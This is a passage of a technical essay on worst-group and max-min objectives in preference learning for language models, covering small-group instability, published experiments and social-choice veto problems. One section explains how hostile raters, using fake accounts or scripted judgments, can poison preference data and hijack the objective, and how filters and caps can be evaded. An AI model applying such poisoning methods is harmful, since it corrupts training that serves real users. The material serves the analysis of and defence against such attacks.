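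A small group's weight can swing sharply even when neither group's loss changes. Suppose both groups have a weight of one half and a loss of 0.69, and the step size for the weights is 0.01. When a comparison from the small group comes up, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by $e^{0.01 \times 201 \times 0.69}$, or about 4, which raises it from 50% to 80% after rescaling. The policy update uses the new weight, so that one comparison moves the policy $0.8 \times 201$, or about 161, times as far as it would in unweighted training at the same learning rate. Over the next 200 steps, the large group's updates bring the weight back to about 50%. If two comparisons from the small group come up in quick succession, its weight reaches 94%.

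Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 in their simulations with the direct preference optimization loss. At that step size, with a multiplier of 201, a single comparison would give the small group almost all the weight. Their own multipliers were much lower. The smaller group in their simulations had a fifth of the data, so its multiplier was 5. The five countries in their language-model experiment supplied between 309 and 712 examples each, so the largest multiplier was about 8. They compared several sampling schemes and chose the most numerically stable, but they did not test it on a very small group.

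A smaller step size or larger batches would make the jumps in the model's parameters smaller. Drawing every group equally often would remove the multiplier. Over 10,050 steps, though, the model would then train on each of the small group's 50 comparisons about 100 times, which makes memorisation more likely.

### Low training loss, poor service

Diana and colleagues prove a bound on how far a group's training error can stray from its true error. If group $i$ has $n_i$ samples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the difference is at most of order

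$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + d\log n_i}{n_i}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. A guarantee about the worst group has to allow for the largest of these differences, so the smallest group determines it. Going from 10,000 samples to 50 makes the main term about nine times larger. For a large neural network, $d$ is so big that the bound guarantees nothing useful, but the dependence on group size is still instructive. Diana and colleagues' held-out tests used large datasets, with groups of a few thousand in one of them. On the small datasets they reported only training results, which cannot reveal this problem.

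Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that a worst-group objective can fail in large networks because they fit every group's training data almost perfectly. They used the waterbird photographs, celebrity portraits and pairs of sentences. The portrait task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. The sentence task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Under standard settings, the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, whether they were trained to minimize the average loss or the worst group's loss. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, the highest one is too, so a worst-group objective has almost nothing left to correct.

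The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group. For the tuned columns, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strength and training length for each method. "Rebalanced" means minimising the average loss while drawing examples from every group equally often.

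| Task | Average objective, standard | Worst-group objective, standard | Average objective, tuned | Rebalanced, tuned | Worst-group objective, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the waterbirds, the worst-group objective helped even under standard settings, an exception to the usual summary of this paper. Rebalancing achieved over 85% of the tuned gain on both photograph tasks without any adaptive weights. On the sentence pairs it did worse than plain averaging, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later made a stronger case for rebalancing in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021), where subsampling or reweighting the groups matched more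 elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. Simulations by Ramesh and colleagues suggest the same for preferences. When groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as their method, and in one case equally well.

Memorisation is easy in preference learning. If the data contain only one judgment on a pair of responses, direct preference optimization can keep lowering its loss by making the rejected response ever less likely. A group-aware policy could do this for all 50 of a small group's comparisons and still respond badly to new prompts from that group. The group's training loss would fall toward zero, and the algorithm would shift weight to other groups. A small group can therefore get too much weight early in training, through chance or sudden jumps in its weight, and too little later. The developer could instead set the weights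 by loss on held-out comparisons, but with only ten of them, an accuracy of 73% would have a standard error of 14 points.

Ramesh and colleagues saw a related failure in a simulation with 300 comparisons split evenly between two groups, one harder to learn than the other. The squared-loss version of their method had a lower worst-group validation loss than the ordinary version but a higher worst-group reward error, which they attribute to overfitting. The standard-loss version of their method did not have this problem.

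### MaxMin-RLHF with a shrinking minority

Mukherjee and colleagues directly tested what happens to max-min training as a group shrinks. They randomly split a set of film reviews into a majority and a minority, with 1% to 20% of the data in the minority. They used automatic scores instead of human raters. The majority's score measured only brevity, while the minority's was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The response with the higher score always won, so the judgments contained no noise. The policy was a GPT-2 model already adapted to film reviews, and the reward models also used GPT-2.

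They compared MaxMin-RLHF and its separate reward models with a repair they call SharedRep-RLHF. The repair gives group $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \rangle,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the network's numerical summary of the prompt and response. The matrix $B$ turns this into $K$ features that all groups share, and $w_u$ holds the group's own weights on them. All the comparisons help to fit $B$, so the majority's data can teach the model what brevity is, and the minority's data mainly has to show how much the minority values it. As a benchmark, the researchers also trained a max-min policy on the true scores. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a policy's response scored higher for the minority than the benchmark policy's did.

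| Minority share, film reviews | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, SharedRep | Minority win rate, MaxMin | Minority win rate, SharedRep | Majority score, MaxMin | Majority score, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21.4% | 25.3% | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25.2% | 26.0% | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28.3% | 31.8% | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 24.0% | 31.5% | 0.523 | 0.750 |
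| With true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | – | – | 0.848 | 0.848 |

Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority group's score fell from 0.673 when its share was 20% to 0.590 when its share was 1%. The score at 20% was already 0.135 below the benchmark, so the smaller share accounts for well under half of the shortfall at 1%. The rest presumably comes from using a small model to learn rewards.

The majority scored even lower than the minority at every minority share. When the minority share was 1%, the majority supplied 99% of the data but scored 0.445 against a benchmark of 0.848. My best reading is that training kept following the minority's reward model, which was too inaccurate to help the minority and had little to do with what the majority wanted.

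Mukherjee and colleagues do not report which group had the lowest learned reward during training, so this is a guess. If it is right, a small group can receive the weight without benefiting from it.

SharedRep-RLHF raised both groups' average scores at all four shares. The researchers chose $K = 2$ after comparing several values on the same task, which may slightly overstate the gains. The majority's win rate was lower than under MaxMin-RLHF at three of the four shares.

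The second task used grade-school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and GPT-2-large for the reward models. Correctness made up 20% of the score for both groups. The other 80% was for brevity in the majority group and step-by-step Socratic explanation in the minority group.

| Minority share, mathematics | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, SharedRep | Minority win rate, MaxMin | Minority win rate, SharedRep | Majority score, MaxMin | Majority score, SharedRep |
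|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| With true rewards | 0.415 | 0.415 | – | – | 0.784 | 0.784 |

MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worst when its share was 5%, not 1%, and SharedRep-RLHF served it slightly worse as its share grew. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, far smaller than these changes, so they probably don't capture how much results vary between training runs. On both score and win rate, SharedRep-RLHF won clearly at shares up to 10% but lost at 15% and 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues nevertheless write that it "dominates" on win rate, and they keep that claim in the 2026 conference version.

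A smaller experiment on chatbot dialogue also shows a problem with the repair. The minority wanted only helpfulness, while the majority mostly wanted harmlessness and had the lower score throughout. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, so the result was worse by the max-min standard.

None of the three experiments included a policy trained on the average objective, so they show how max-min training degrades when data is scarce, but not whether a 1% minority would have been better off under the average objective.

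### Shared features, pessimism and minimum sizes

Sharing features makes sense when groups have something in common, and the film reviews suggest that it can help a lot. The theoretical case is weaker than Mukherjee and colleagues present it. With separate reward models, the bound on the error in a group's reward parameters shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the group's number of comparisons. They claim that sharing improves this to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for every group, where $N$ is the total. This can't hold in general, because a group with no comparisons would get the same guarantee even though the data would contain no information about its weights $w_u$. A more plausible bound has one term for the shared features, which shrinks as $N$ grows, and another for the group's own weights, which shrinks as $N_u$ grows. That would still improve on separate models, since learning $K$ weights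 takes far less data than learning a full reward model.

Their algorithm also uses pessimism, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward so that the policy avoids responses that the data cover poorly. The penalty depends on the pooled data and is the same for every group, so it doesn't give small groups extra protection. Their lists of training settings don't include a value for the penalty, so the experiments may not have used it.

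A penalty that depends on group size would have a larger effect, but some of that effect would be harmful. Sagawa and colleagues tried something similar by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. Before this adjustment, even with strong regularisation, the smallest waterbird group was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on that task and from 86.7% to 87.8% on hair colour. When $C$ was too large, the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

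The adjustment counters overfitting by giving small groups more weight, which makes false alarms more common. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 73%, subtracting one standard error from each estimate raises the chance that the small group looks worst from 32% to 67%. Adding a standard error instead would cut that chance to about 8%, but a small group whose true accuracy was 67% would then go undetected about two-thirds of the time. Whatever adjustment for uncertainty they use, developers have to decide which mistake is worse.

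Setting a minimum group size at least makes it clear when a group has too few comparisons to be ranked reliably. To keep the chance of a wrong ranking at 5% when the true accuracies are 70% and 73%, the small group needs about 630 comparisons. If its true accuracy is 80%, about 45 are enough. These figures assume independent comparisons, so 630 judgments from a handful of raters would provide less information. But a minimum size excludes the small groups that the objective should protect, and merging them into larger groups lets the majority in those groups outweigh them.

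Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also warn that very fine-grained groups may lack enough data for reliable training. They instead learn a collection of reward functions without dividing raters into groups. The functions are weighted so that, for any pair of responses, the share preferring one response matches the share of raters who do. But this gives tiny minorities little protection, because leaving out a group that makes up 1% of raters changes the predicted share by at most one percentage point on any pair, which adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error of an otherwise perfect collection.

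Collecting more comparisons from the small group reduces both kinds of ranking mistake, as well as the jolts and the overfitting. Increasing the group's comparisons from 50 to 630 would take 580 new ones, which is few compared with the 10,000 the large group has already supplied.

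## How corrupted or hostile groups exploit the objective

Noisy groups and small groups distort worst-group training unintentionally, but some raters may do so deliberately. A competitor or a political campaign can open accounts and submit judgments meant to make the model worse. Accidents such as a broken labelling script can produce similar data. In both cases, the judgments don't reflect what anyone wants from the model. They differ from sincere dissent, where a group blocks a response it dislikes, and from self-interested exaggeration, where raters overstate their real preferences.

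### How 1% of raters can decide the outcome

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 99% of raters score response A at 0.8 and response B at 0.4. The other 1% are hostile, form their own group, and report 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Response | Honest 99% | Hostile 1% | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.4 |

The average objective picks A. The worst-group objective picks B, which halves the score of nearly everyone.

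Under averaging, a hostile share $\epsilon$ of raters can reverse a choice only if the honest raters' scores for the two responses differ by less than $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. For 1% of raters that is about 0.01, so they can reverse only near-ties. The minimum over groups doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, so a group of one hostile rater would have the same effect as a group of a million.

A policy that can mix its answers does slightly better. If it answers A with probability $p$, the honest group scores $0.4 + 0.4p$ and the hostile group appears to score $0.5(1-p)$. The lower of the two is highest at $p = 1/9$, so the policy answers A 11% of the time. But the attackers can prevent this by lowering their reported score for B to 0.1. They then look worst off whatever the policy does, so it always answers B. They can also promote a response C that honest raters score at 0. By reporting 0.01 for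 C and 0 for everything else, they get a policy that answers C about 99% of the time.

The repairs for noisy groups only partly help against attackers. Attackers who always give the same answer have a noise floor of zero, so subtracting the floor changes nothing. If they report 0 for A and 1 for B, minimising the worst regret produces A 29% of the time, and rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 produces A half the time. Both methods do better than the raw minimum, but they still give 1% of raters far more than 1% of the influence.

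Attackers can also divert training through the group weights. In Ramesh and colleagues' method, fake accounts that answer at random gain weight just as a noisy group does. Because the method's policy is group-aware, the hostile group's answers need not affect the responses other groups receive, but those groups lose training effort.

### How attackers could get a group of their own

An attacker first needs control of a group. If the developer groups raters by a self-reported label, such as country, the smallest group is the easiest to take over. Fifty-one fake accounts outnumber the honest raters in a group of fifty, regardless of how large the other groups are.

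Clustering may make the attack even easier, though this is inferred from how the algorithm works rather than from experiments. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, and a single model can fit accounts that follow one script very well. Suppose every comparison is between a response like A and a response like B. Half of the honest raters pick A 95% of the time, the other half pick it 85% of the time, and 1% of all accounts are fake and always pick B. The developer asks for two groups and has many comparisons per rater.

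With one reward model for all raters, the average log loss is 0.344. Separating the two kinds of honest raters, with the fake accounts joining the less decided half, lowers it to 0.326. Separating the fake accounts from everyone else fits better, with a loss of 0.322. The max-min stage would then weigh all the honest raters against the fake ones, and the real difference among honest raters would be averaged out. If only 0.5% of accounts were fake, the split between honest raters would fit better. The algorithm can also settle on a grouping that isn't the best fit, so attackers couldn't count on being separated from the honest raters.

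### What bad data do to worst-case training

Hashimoto and colleagues already saw the problem in 2018. Their method, which needs no group labels, ignores every example whose loss $\ell$ is below a threshold $\eta$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\big]$$

over the rest, so the worse an example fits, the harder it pulls on the model. In a simulation, this kept accuracy on a minority at 75% even when the minority had shrunk to 1% of users. Nothing in the method checks that such a 1% are real users with real needs.

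In their example, users want either −1 or 1. When only 10% want 1, their method answers close to 0 instead of −1. If those 10% were fake users, they would have moved the answer about halfway to the one they wanted. Under a strict worst-group objective, they could move it further by lying about what they want. If they asked for 3, the answer would be 1, whereas the average objective would still give −1. Hashimoto and colleagues warned that an adversary's high-loss data can easily resemble a minority's. They left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such data.

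*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much outliers matter using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training records. It compared ordinary averaging with two worst-case methods, the one from Hashimoto and colleagues and a simpler one that minimises the mean loss over the worst-fitting share of the data. Both worst-case methods were less accurate than averaging, even on the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then fitted an ordinary model, deleted the 200 records it fitted worst, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining records, both worst-case methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned data, averaging got only slightly worse, while the worst-case methods got much worse.

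The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew which data were wrong. On the original data, no method got much more than 69% of the test cases right, so many of the deleted records probably described real people who were hard to predict.

Experiments in federated learning test something closer to hostile groups. Many devices train a model together, each on its own data, and a server combines the updates they send. Each device is in effect a group. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels on some devices with random ones and measured average accuracy on the uncorrupted devices. The fairness-weighted method they tested gives extra weight to devices with high loss, and a setting $t$ controls how much. Agnostic federated learning, which optimises for the worst-off devices, is a special case of this method. The table shows results for the method at the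 mild setting $t = 1$, for Ditto, the researchers' own method, and for training a separate model on each device.

| Task and method | No attack | 20% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, averaging | 91.1% | 89.7% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Clothing images, fairness-weighted | 90.9% | 75.1% | 63.7% | 54.7% |
| Clothing images, separate models | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
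| Clothing images, Ditto | 94.3% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| Handwriting, averaging | 80.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% | 57.4% |
| Handwriting, fairness-weighted | 80.9% | 63.6% | 56.2% | 47.8% |
| Handwriting, separate models | 62.8% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 60.7% |
| Handwriting, Ditto | 83.4% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 67.2% |

With a fifth of the devices corrupted, averaging lost 1.4 points on clothing and 3.1 on handwriting, while the fairness-weighted method lost 15.8 and 17.3. Raising $t$ to 2 and then 5 made the fairness-weighted method more vulnerable, which suggests that a strict worst-group objective would do even worse. The corrupted shares tested are much larger than 1%, though, so the table doesn't show how small an attack can be and still succeed.

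Averaging is also vulnerable. Its accuracy on clothing fell to 75.3% when 10% of devices scaled up their updates to dominate the others. Raters who can only pick between two responses can't increase their influence this way, unless training gives their comparisons extra weight because their group is small.

Language models also provide evidence, though from an accident rather than an attack, and with groups of tasks rather than people. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate three specialist models, for mathematics, code and following instructions. They first used the standard worst-group update, which sets each group's weight according to its accumulated loss. Within a dozen steps, the measured gap between the model and the code specialist rose to about 30 times its usual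 level. The weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until training ended, even though code was no longer the worst domain. An attacker who can cause one brief burst of loss might therefore gain lasting influence.

### Throwing out the data that fit worst

The standard defence in statistics is to discard outliers, and Zhai and colleagues built this into worst-case training. At every step, their method sorts a batch by loss, deletes the share $\epsilon$ with the highest loss, and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. With 1,000 examples, $\epsilon = 1\%$ and a focus on the worst tenth, it deletes 10 examples and minimises the mean loss over the worst 99 of the remaining 990. The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group. "Worst share" refers to the simpler objective and "squared excess" to that of Hashimoto and colleagues.

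| Task | Averaging | Worst share | Worst share, trimmed | Squared excess | Squared excess, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming raised the score in all six comparisons. The comparisons favored trimming because the researchers tuned $\epsilon$ for the best worst-group accuracy, and $\epsilon = 0$ is the untrimmed method. They also used group labels to choose the final models, which a developer without labels couldn't do.

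The paper presents the method as a positive answer to the open question of Hashimoto and colleagues. That seems too generous. On the portraits, trimming 0.5% of the data gave the highest worst-group accuracy, and trimming too much lowered it. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so trimming slightly more than 0.5% could in principle delete the whole group.

Their theory has the same limit. If the smallest group has share $\alpha$ and the root-mean-square loss is at most $\sigma$, they prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the trimmed objective and

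$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}.$$

When the smallest group and the corrupted share are each 1% of the data, the bound is about $30\sigma$. But a group of 1% can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha} = 10\sigma$, whatever the training method, so the bound adds no information. It becomes informative only when the corrupted share is below roughly a ninth of the smallest group's share, or about 0.1% of the data for a 1% minority.

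More recent work proves stronger results for a different goal. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, allow an adversary to inspect the training data and replace a share $\epsilon$ of it with arbitrary data. For linear models with suitable losses, their algorithm's error grows only as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, provided that the clean data are not too spread out. The algorithm protects against test data that shift a limited distance from the clean data, but it does not guarantee good performance for a group that makes up 1% of the data. They also warn that worst-case objectives that reweight the data, like Hashimoto's and Zhai's, can amplify outliers. Filtering is still popular, and Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, add a filter for badly fitting observations to another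 method for handling uncertainty about the data.

Taken to its conclusion, the defence turns the worst-group objective upside down. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, choose the model and the weights $\alpha_i$ together to minimise

$$\sum_i \alpha_i L_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of device $i$ and $m_i$ its number of examples. For a given model, the best weights are proportional to $m_i(\mu - L_i)$, and a device whose loss exceeds the threshold $\mu$ gets no weight at all. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero, the device with the lowest loss gets everything. The method worked well against shuffled and flipped labels, with up to 30% better accuracy than rival methods. It assumes that corrupted devices have higher losses than honest ones. A sincere minority that disagrees with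 everyone else also has a high loss, and would lose its weight for that reason.

No filter that uses only the judgments can avoid this problem. In the opening example, a sincere group that scores A at 0 and B at 0.5 submits the same data as the hostile group. Suppose the developer must choose one response and cares about the worst-off honest rater.

| Developer's decision | Score if the 1% are hostile | Score if the 1% are sincere |
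|---|---|---|
| Keep the group and pick B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discard the group and pick A | 0.8 | 0 |

Discarding the group gives the higher expected score if it is more likely than not to be hostile, but the judgments contain no information about how likely that is.

### Information from outside the judgments

One source of outside information is a small set of examples that the developer trusts. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning in which each device multiplies its update by its own loss, so that badly served devices count for more. The server receives only the product, so it can't tell from size alone whether a large update comes from an honest device with a high loss or from an attacker who has inflated it. An earlier filter that rejects the largest updates threw out 22% to 36% of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest devices, depending on the task,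 and up to 92% under the worst attack. It caught only 61% to 69% of the attackers' updates.

FUSE uses 20 trusted examples per class to work out what an update from each class should look like. It then rejects updates that are implausibly large or that no mixture of classes could produce. Across seven kinds of attack, it rejected on average between 0% and 10% of the updates from the worst-served honest devices, depending on the task, and caught 86% to nearly 100% of the attackers' updates. But on a news-classification task, it caught none of the updates from one kind of attack and rejected 68% of the updates from the worst-served honest devices. On a photo-classification task, accuracy under the most damaging attack was 73.9% with FUSE, against 43.8% with the best alternative.

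The method requires an estimate of the number of attackers. When this estimate stayed at four while the true number fell to zero, accuracy held up, but the filter rejected honest devices in place of the missing attackers. The worst-case share of fairness weight left after filtering fell from 84% to 61%. Attackers who know the tests can also design attacks that pass them, and one such attack cut accuracy on the photos from 82.4% to 65.6%.

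A more basic obstacle to using FUSE in preference learning is its assumption that honest devices agree about what each class looks like and differ only in how many examples of each they hold. Honest raters disagree about which response is better, so a trusted answer to a disputed question would be one group's opinion. Trusted questions could still cover points that no sincere group disputes, such as whether gibberish is a good reply. These would catch careless accounts and attackers who answer every question falsely, but not attackers who lie only on the questions they care about.

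Repeated questions have a similar weakness. Saravanan and colleagues proposed them to distinguish stable disagreement from guessing, and these questions should expose accounts that answer at random. But a script that always picks B will pass because its answers never change, and it may seem more sincere than a thoughtful person who changes her mind.

Identity verification makes it harder for one person to control many accounts. If each account needs a real person, and each claim to belong to a country needs proof, then outnumbering a group of 50 takes 51 recruits instead of one person with a script. Verification can't show that a real person is answering in good faith. It also does little to protect an objective that gives a group of one as much power as a group of thousands, so it needs to be combined with a minimum group size or a limit on each group's weight.

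A cap on group weight limits what attackers can do, though it doesn't identify them. If a hostile group can have at most a share $c$ of the total weight, it can overturn only those choices where everyone else's scores differ by less than $c/(1-c)$. With a cap of 10%, the limit is 0.11. In the opening example, everyone else's scores differ by 0.4, so the policy would answer A whatever the attackers reported. The drawback is that a sincere 1% minority would lose that choice too. The minority would still have ten times the influence that averaging gives it, enough to win where the majority has only a mild preference.

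Chen and colleagues apply such limits by clipping each new measurement to a range around its recent median, recomputing the weights at every update instead of accumulating them, and restricting how far a lagging domain's share can rise. They tested clipping by replaying a training run with a one-step spike of 64 times the normal level. Forty steps after the spike, the shares were still off by 0.027 without clipping and by 0.002 with it. Clipping doesn't filter out a sustained rise, so a patient attacker could get past it, leaving only the limit on shares.

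Where the policy may answer people differently, separate models contain much of the damage. Ditto trains a shared model $w$ and gives each device $k$ its own model $v_k$, which minimises

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on that device's data. A small $\lambda$ lets the device ignore a corrupted shared model, and a large one lets it borrow more from the others. In the table above, Ditto beat both averaging and separate models at every level of label corruption. The researchers did assume that devices could tell whether an attack was strong, and used this to set $\lambda$. The preference-learning counterpart would be a group-aware policy kept close to a shared one. It would be no help to visitors whose group the policy doesn't know, since they all get the shared answer.

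A shared policy needs a cap on each group's weight, but attackers can get around a fixed cap by splitting into more groups. With a cap of 10%, ten fake groups could together take all the weight. Tying the cap to headcount prevents this. If a group's weight can't exceed ten times its share of verified raters, hostile raters who make up 1% of the total can get at most 10% of the weight, however many groups they form.

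## When one group can block what every other group wants

A worst-group objective can give one group power over all the others even when the data are clean and the raters are honest. Suppose ten groups judge three responses sincerely, and the developer measures their scores accurately on a scale that means the same thing to every group.

| Response | Each of nine groups | Tenth group | Average | Minimum |
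|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.345 | 0.3 |
| Status quo | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The worst-group objective picks B, even though nine groups strongly prefer A and the tenth prefers B by only 0.1. The tenth group thus vetoes an outcome that every other group prefers. If B weren't available, the policy would stay at the status quo, because A would leave the tenth group 0.05 worse off. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002) report the standard criticism of such rules, which is that they give the slightest gain to the worst off absolute priority over very large losses to everyone else.

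The penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens the veto somewhat. The tenth group has the lowest score under every mix of A and B, so training maximises that group's score minus the penalty. This multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is only 2.7, and a policy that began evenly split between A and B would still answer A 27% of the time. At $\beta = 0.02$ it would answer A less than 1% of the time. The examples below omit the penalty.

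### When mixing answers helps

A policy can vary its answer at random. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models already respond at random, and that always giving one answer to a controversial question may be unfair to one side. But if the policy answers A with probability $p$, the nine groups score $0.35 + 0.55p$ and the tenth scores $0.3 - 0.1p$. The tenth group always scores lowest, so $p = 0$ maximizes the worst-group score.

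In the toy case of two opposed groups, by contrast, an even lottery gives each group 0.5. Neither can block the other, because whichever group is worse off under one answer prefers the other answer. In general, mixing responses A and B achieves a higher minimum than either alone exactly when every group that is lowest under A prefers B and every group that is lowest under B prefers A. The ten-group example fails this condition because the tenth group is lowest under both responses and cannot prefer each to the other.

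If the nine groups scored B at 0 instead of 0.35, they would have the lowest scores under B, and the policy would answer A 30% of the time. They would get their favourite more often because they disliked the alternative more, which gives raters a reason to exaggerate their dislike.

Whether a lottery is fair to the loser depends on whether scores are measured before or after the draw. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss an example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which one of two identical people can receive a unit of benefit. Tossing a fair coin gives each an expected score of 0.5, but one ends up with nothing. A rule that takes the minimum of the expected scores ranks the coin toss above choosing one person outright, while a rule that takes the minimum after the toss ranks the two options equally. Worst-group training uses expected scores, which seems reasonable for a model that answers similar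 questions thousands of times, but less so for a rare question where one bad answer does lasting harm.

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, propose a different lottery for systems that repeatedly choose actions affecting several parties. Each of $N$ parties controls $1/N$ of the probability and places it on its favourite action. With ten groups, the policy would answer A 90% of the time. Nine groups would score 0.845 and the tenth 0.21. The tenth group could no longer veto A, but it would end up below the status quo. The lottery guarantees each party at least $1/N$ of its best achievable score, but for the tenth group that guarantee is only 0.03. Caiata and colleagues defend the method as giving everyone an equal voice, and accept that outcomes may be worse.

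A group-aware policy removes the veto if each group cares only about the answers it receives. The policy can give A to the nine groups and B to the tenth, for scores of 0.9 and 0.3. As with a noisy group, though, the worst-group objective doesn't reward giving the nine groups A, because the minimum is 0.3 either way. A group-aware policy also doesn't help if the tenth group objects to what others are told. If A contains instructions for harassing the tenth group's members, they would still object to the other nine groups receiving it.

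### Who holds the veto

The group with the lowest score can block what the others want, and that group can be a majority. Suppose 60% of raters form a group that scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.3, while the other 40% score A at 0.9 and B at 0.35. Averaging over raters picks A, by 0.48 to 0.32, but the worst-group objective picks B. The majority blocks the minority's choice in this case because the objective protects a minority only when it is also the worst-off group.

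The veto can also pass from one group to another. Suppose the developer improves the model's grasp of the tenth group's dialect, which raises that group's score for every response by 0.2, to 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. The other nine groups now have the lowest score under B, at 0.35, and they prefer A. The policy therefore mixes the two responses, answering A 23% of the time, and every group averages 0.477. If the dialect improvement were worth 0.7, the policy would always answer A. The tenth group would still prefer B by 0.1, but its score under A would no longer be low enough for the objective to favor B.

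In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, a dictator is a particular person, fixed in advance, whose strict preferences always prevail. A worst-group objective gives no group such a permanent privilege, because swapping two groups' scores leaves the chosen response unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues summarise research showing that a rule that uses only rankings can avoid dictators, ruling cliques and fixed vetoers only if the choice between two options may depend on how people rank other options. Worst-group objectives avoid fixed vetoers by using scores instead of rankings, but they give the same kind of power to whichever group scores lowest.

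### Positional dictatorship

Louis Gevers in 1979 and Kevin Roberts in 1980 identified conditions that let one group block what every other group wants. Suppose a rule ranks options using only the groups' scores, treats all groups alike, and favours any option that every group prefers. Suppose also that the scores show which groups are better off than others, but not by how much, so stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for everyone must leave the ranking unchanged. Under these conditions, the rule compares options by the score at one fixed rank, such as the lowest or the third lowest, and the option with the higher score at that rank wins whenever the two differ. This is called positional dictatorship, and maximin, the plain worst-group rule, is the case where the lowest rank decides.

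An example with two groups shows why. An unequal option gives them scores of 1 and 4, and a more equal one gives them 2 and 3. If the rule ranked these options equally, it would also rank the unequal option equally with one that gives 2.5 and 3.5, because stretching the scale turns one comparison into the other. The option giving 2 and 3 would then tie with the one giving 2.5 and 3.5, even though both groups prefer the latter. The rule must therefore rank one of the two original options higher. If it favours the more equal one, then by the same argument it must do so in every conflict where the scores fall in the same order, however little the worse-off group gains.

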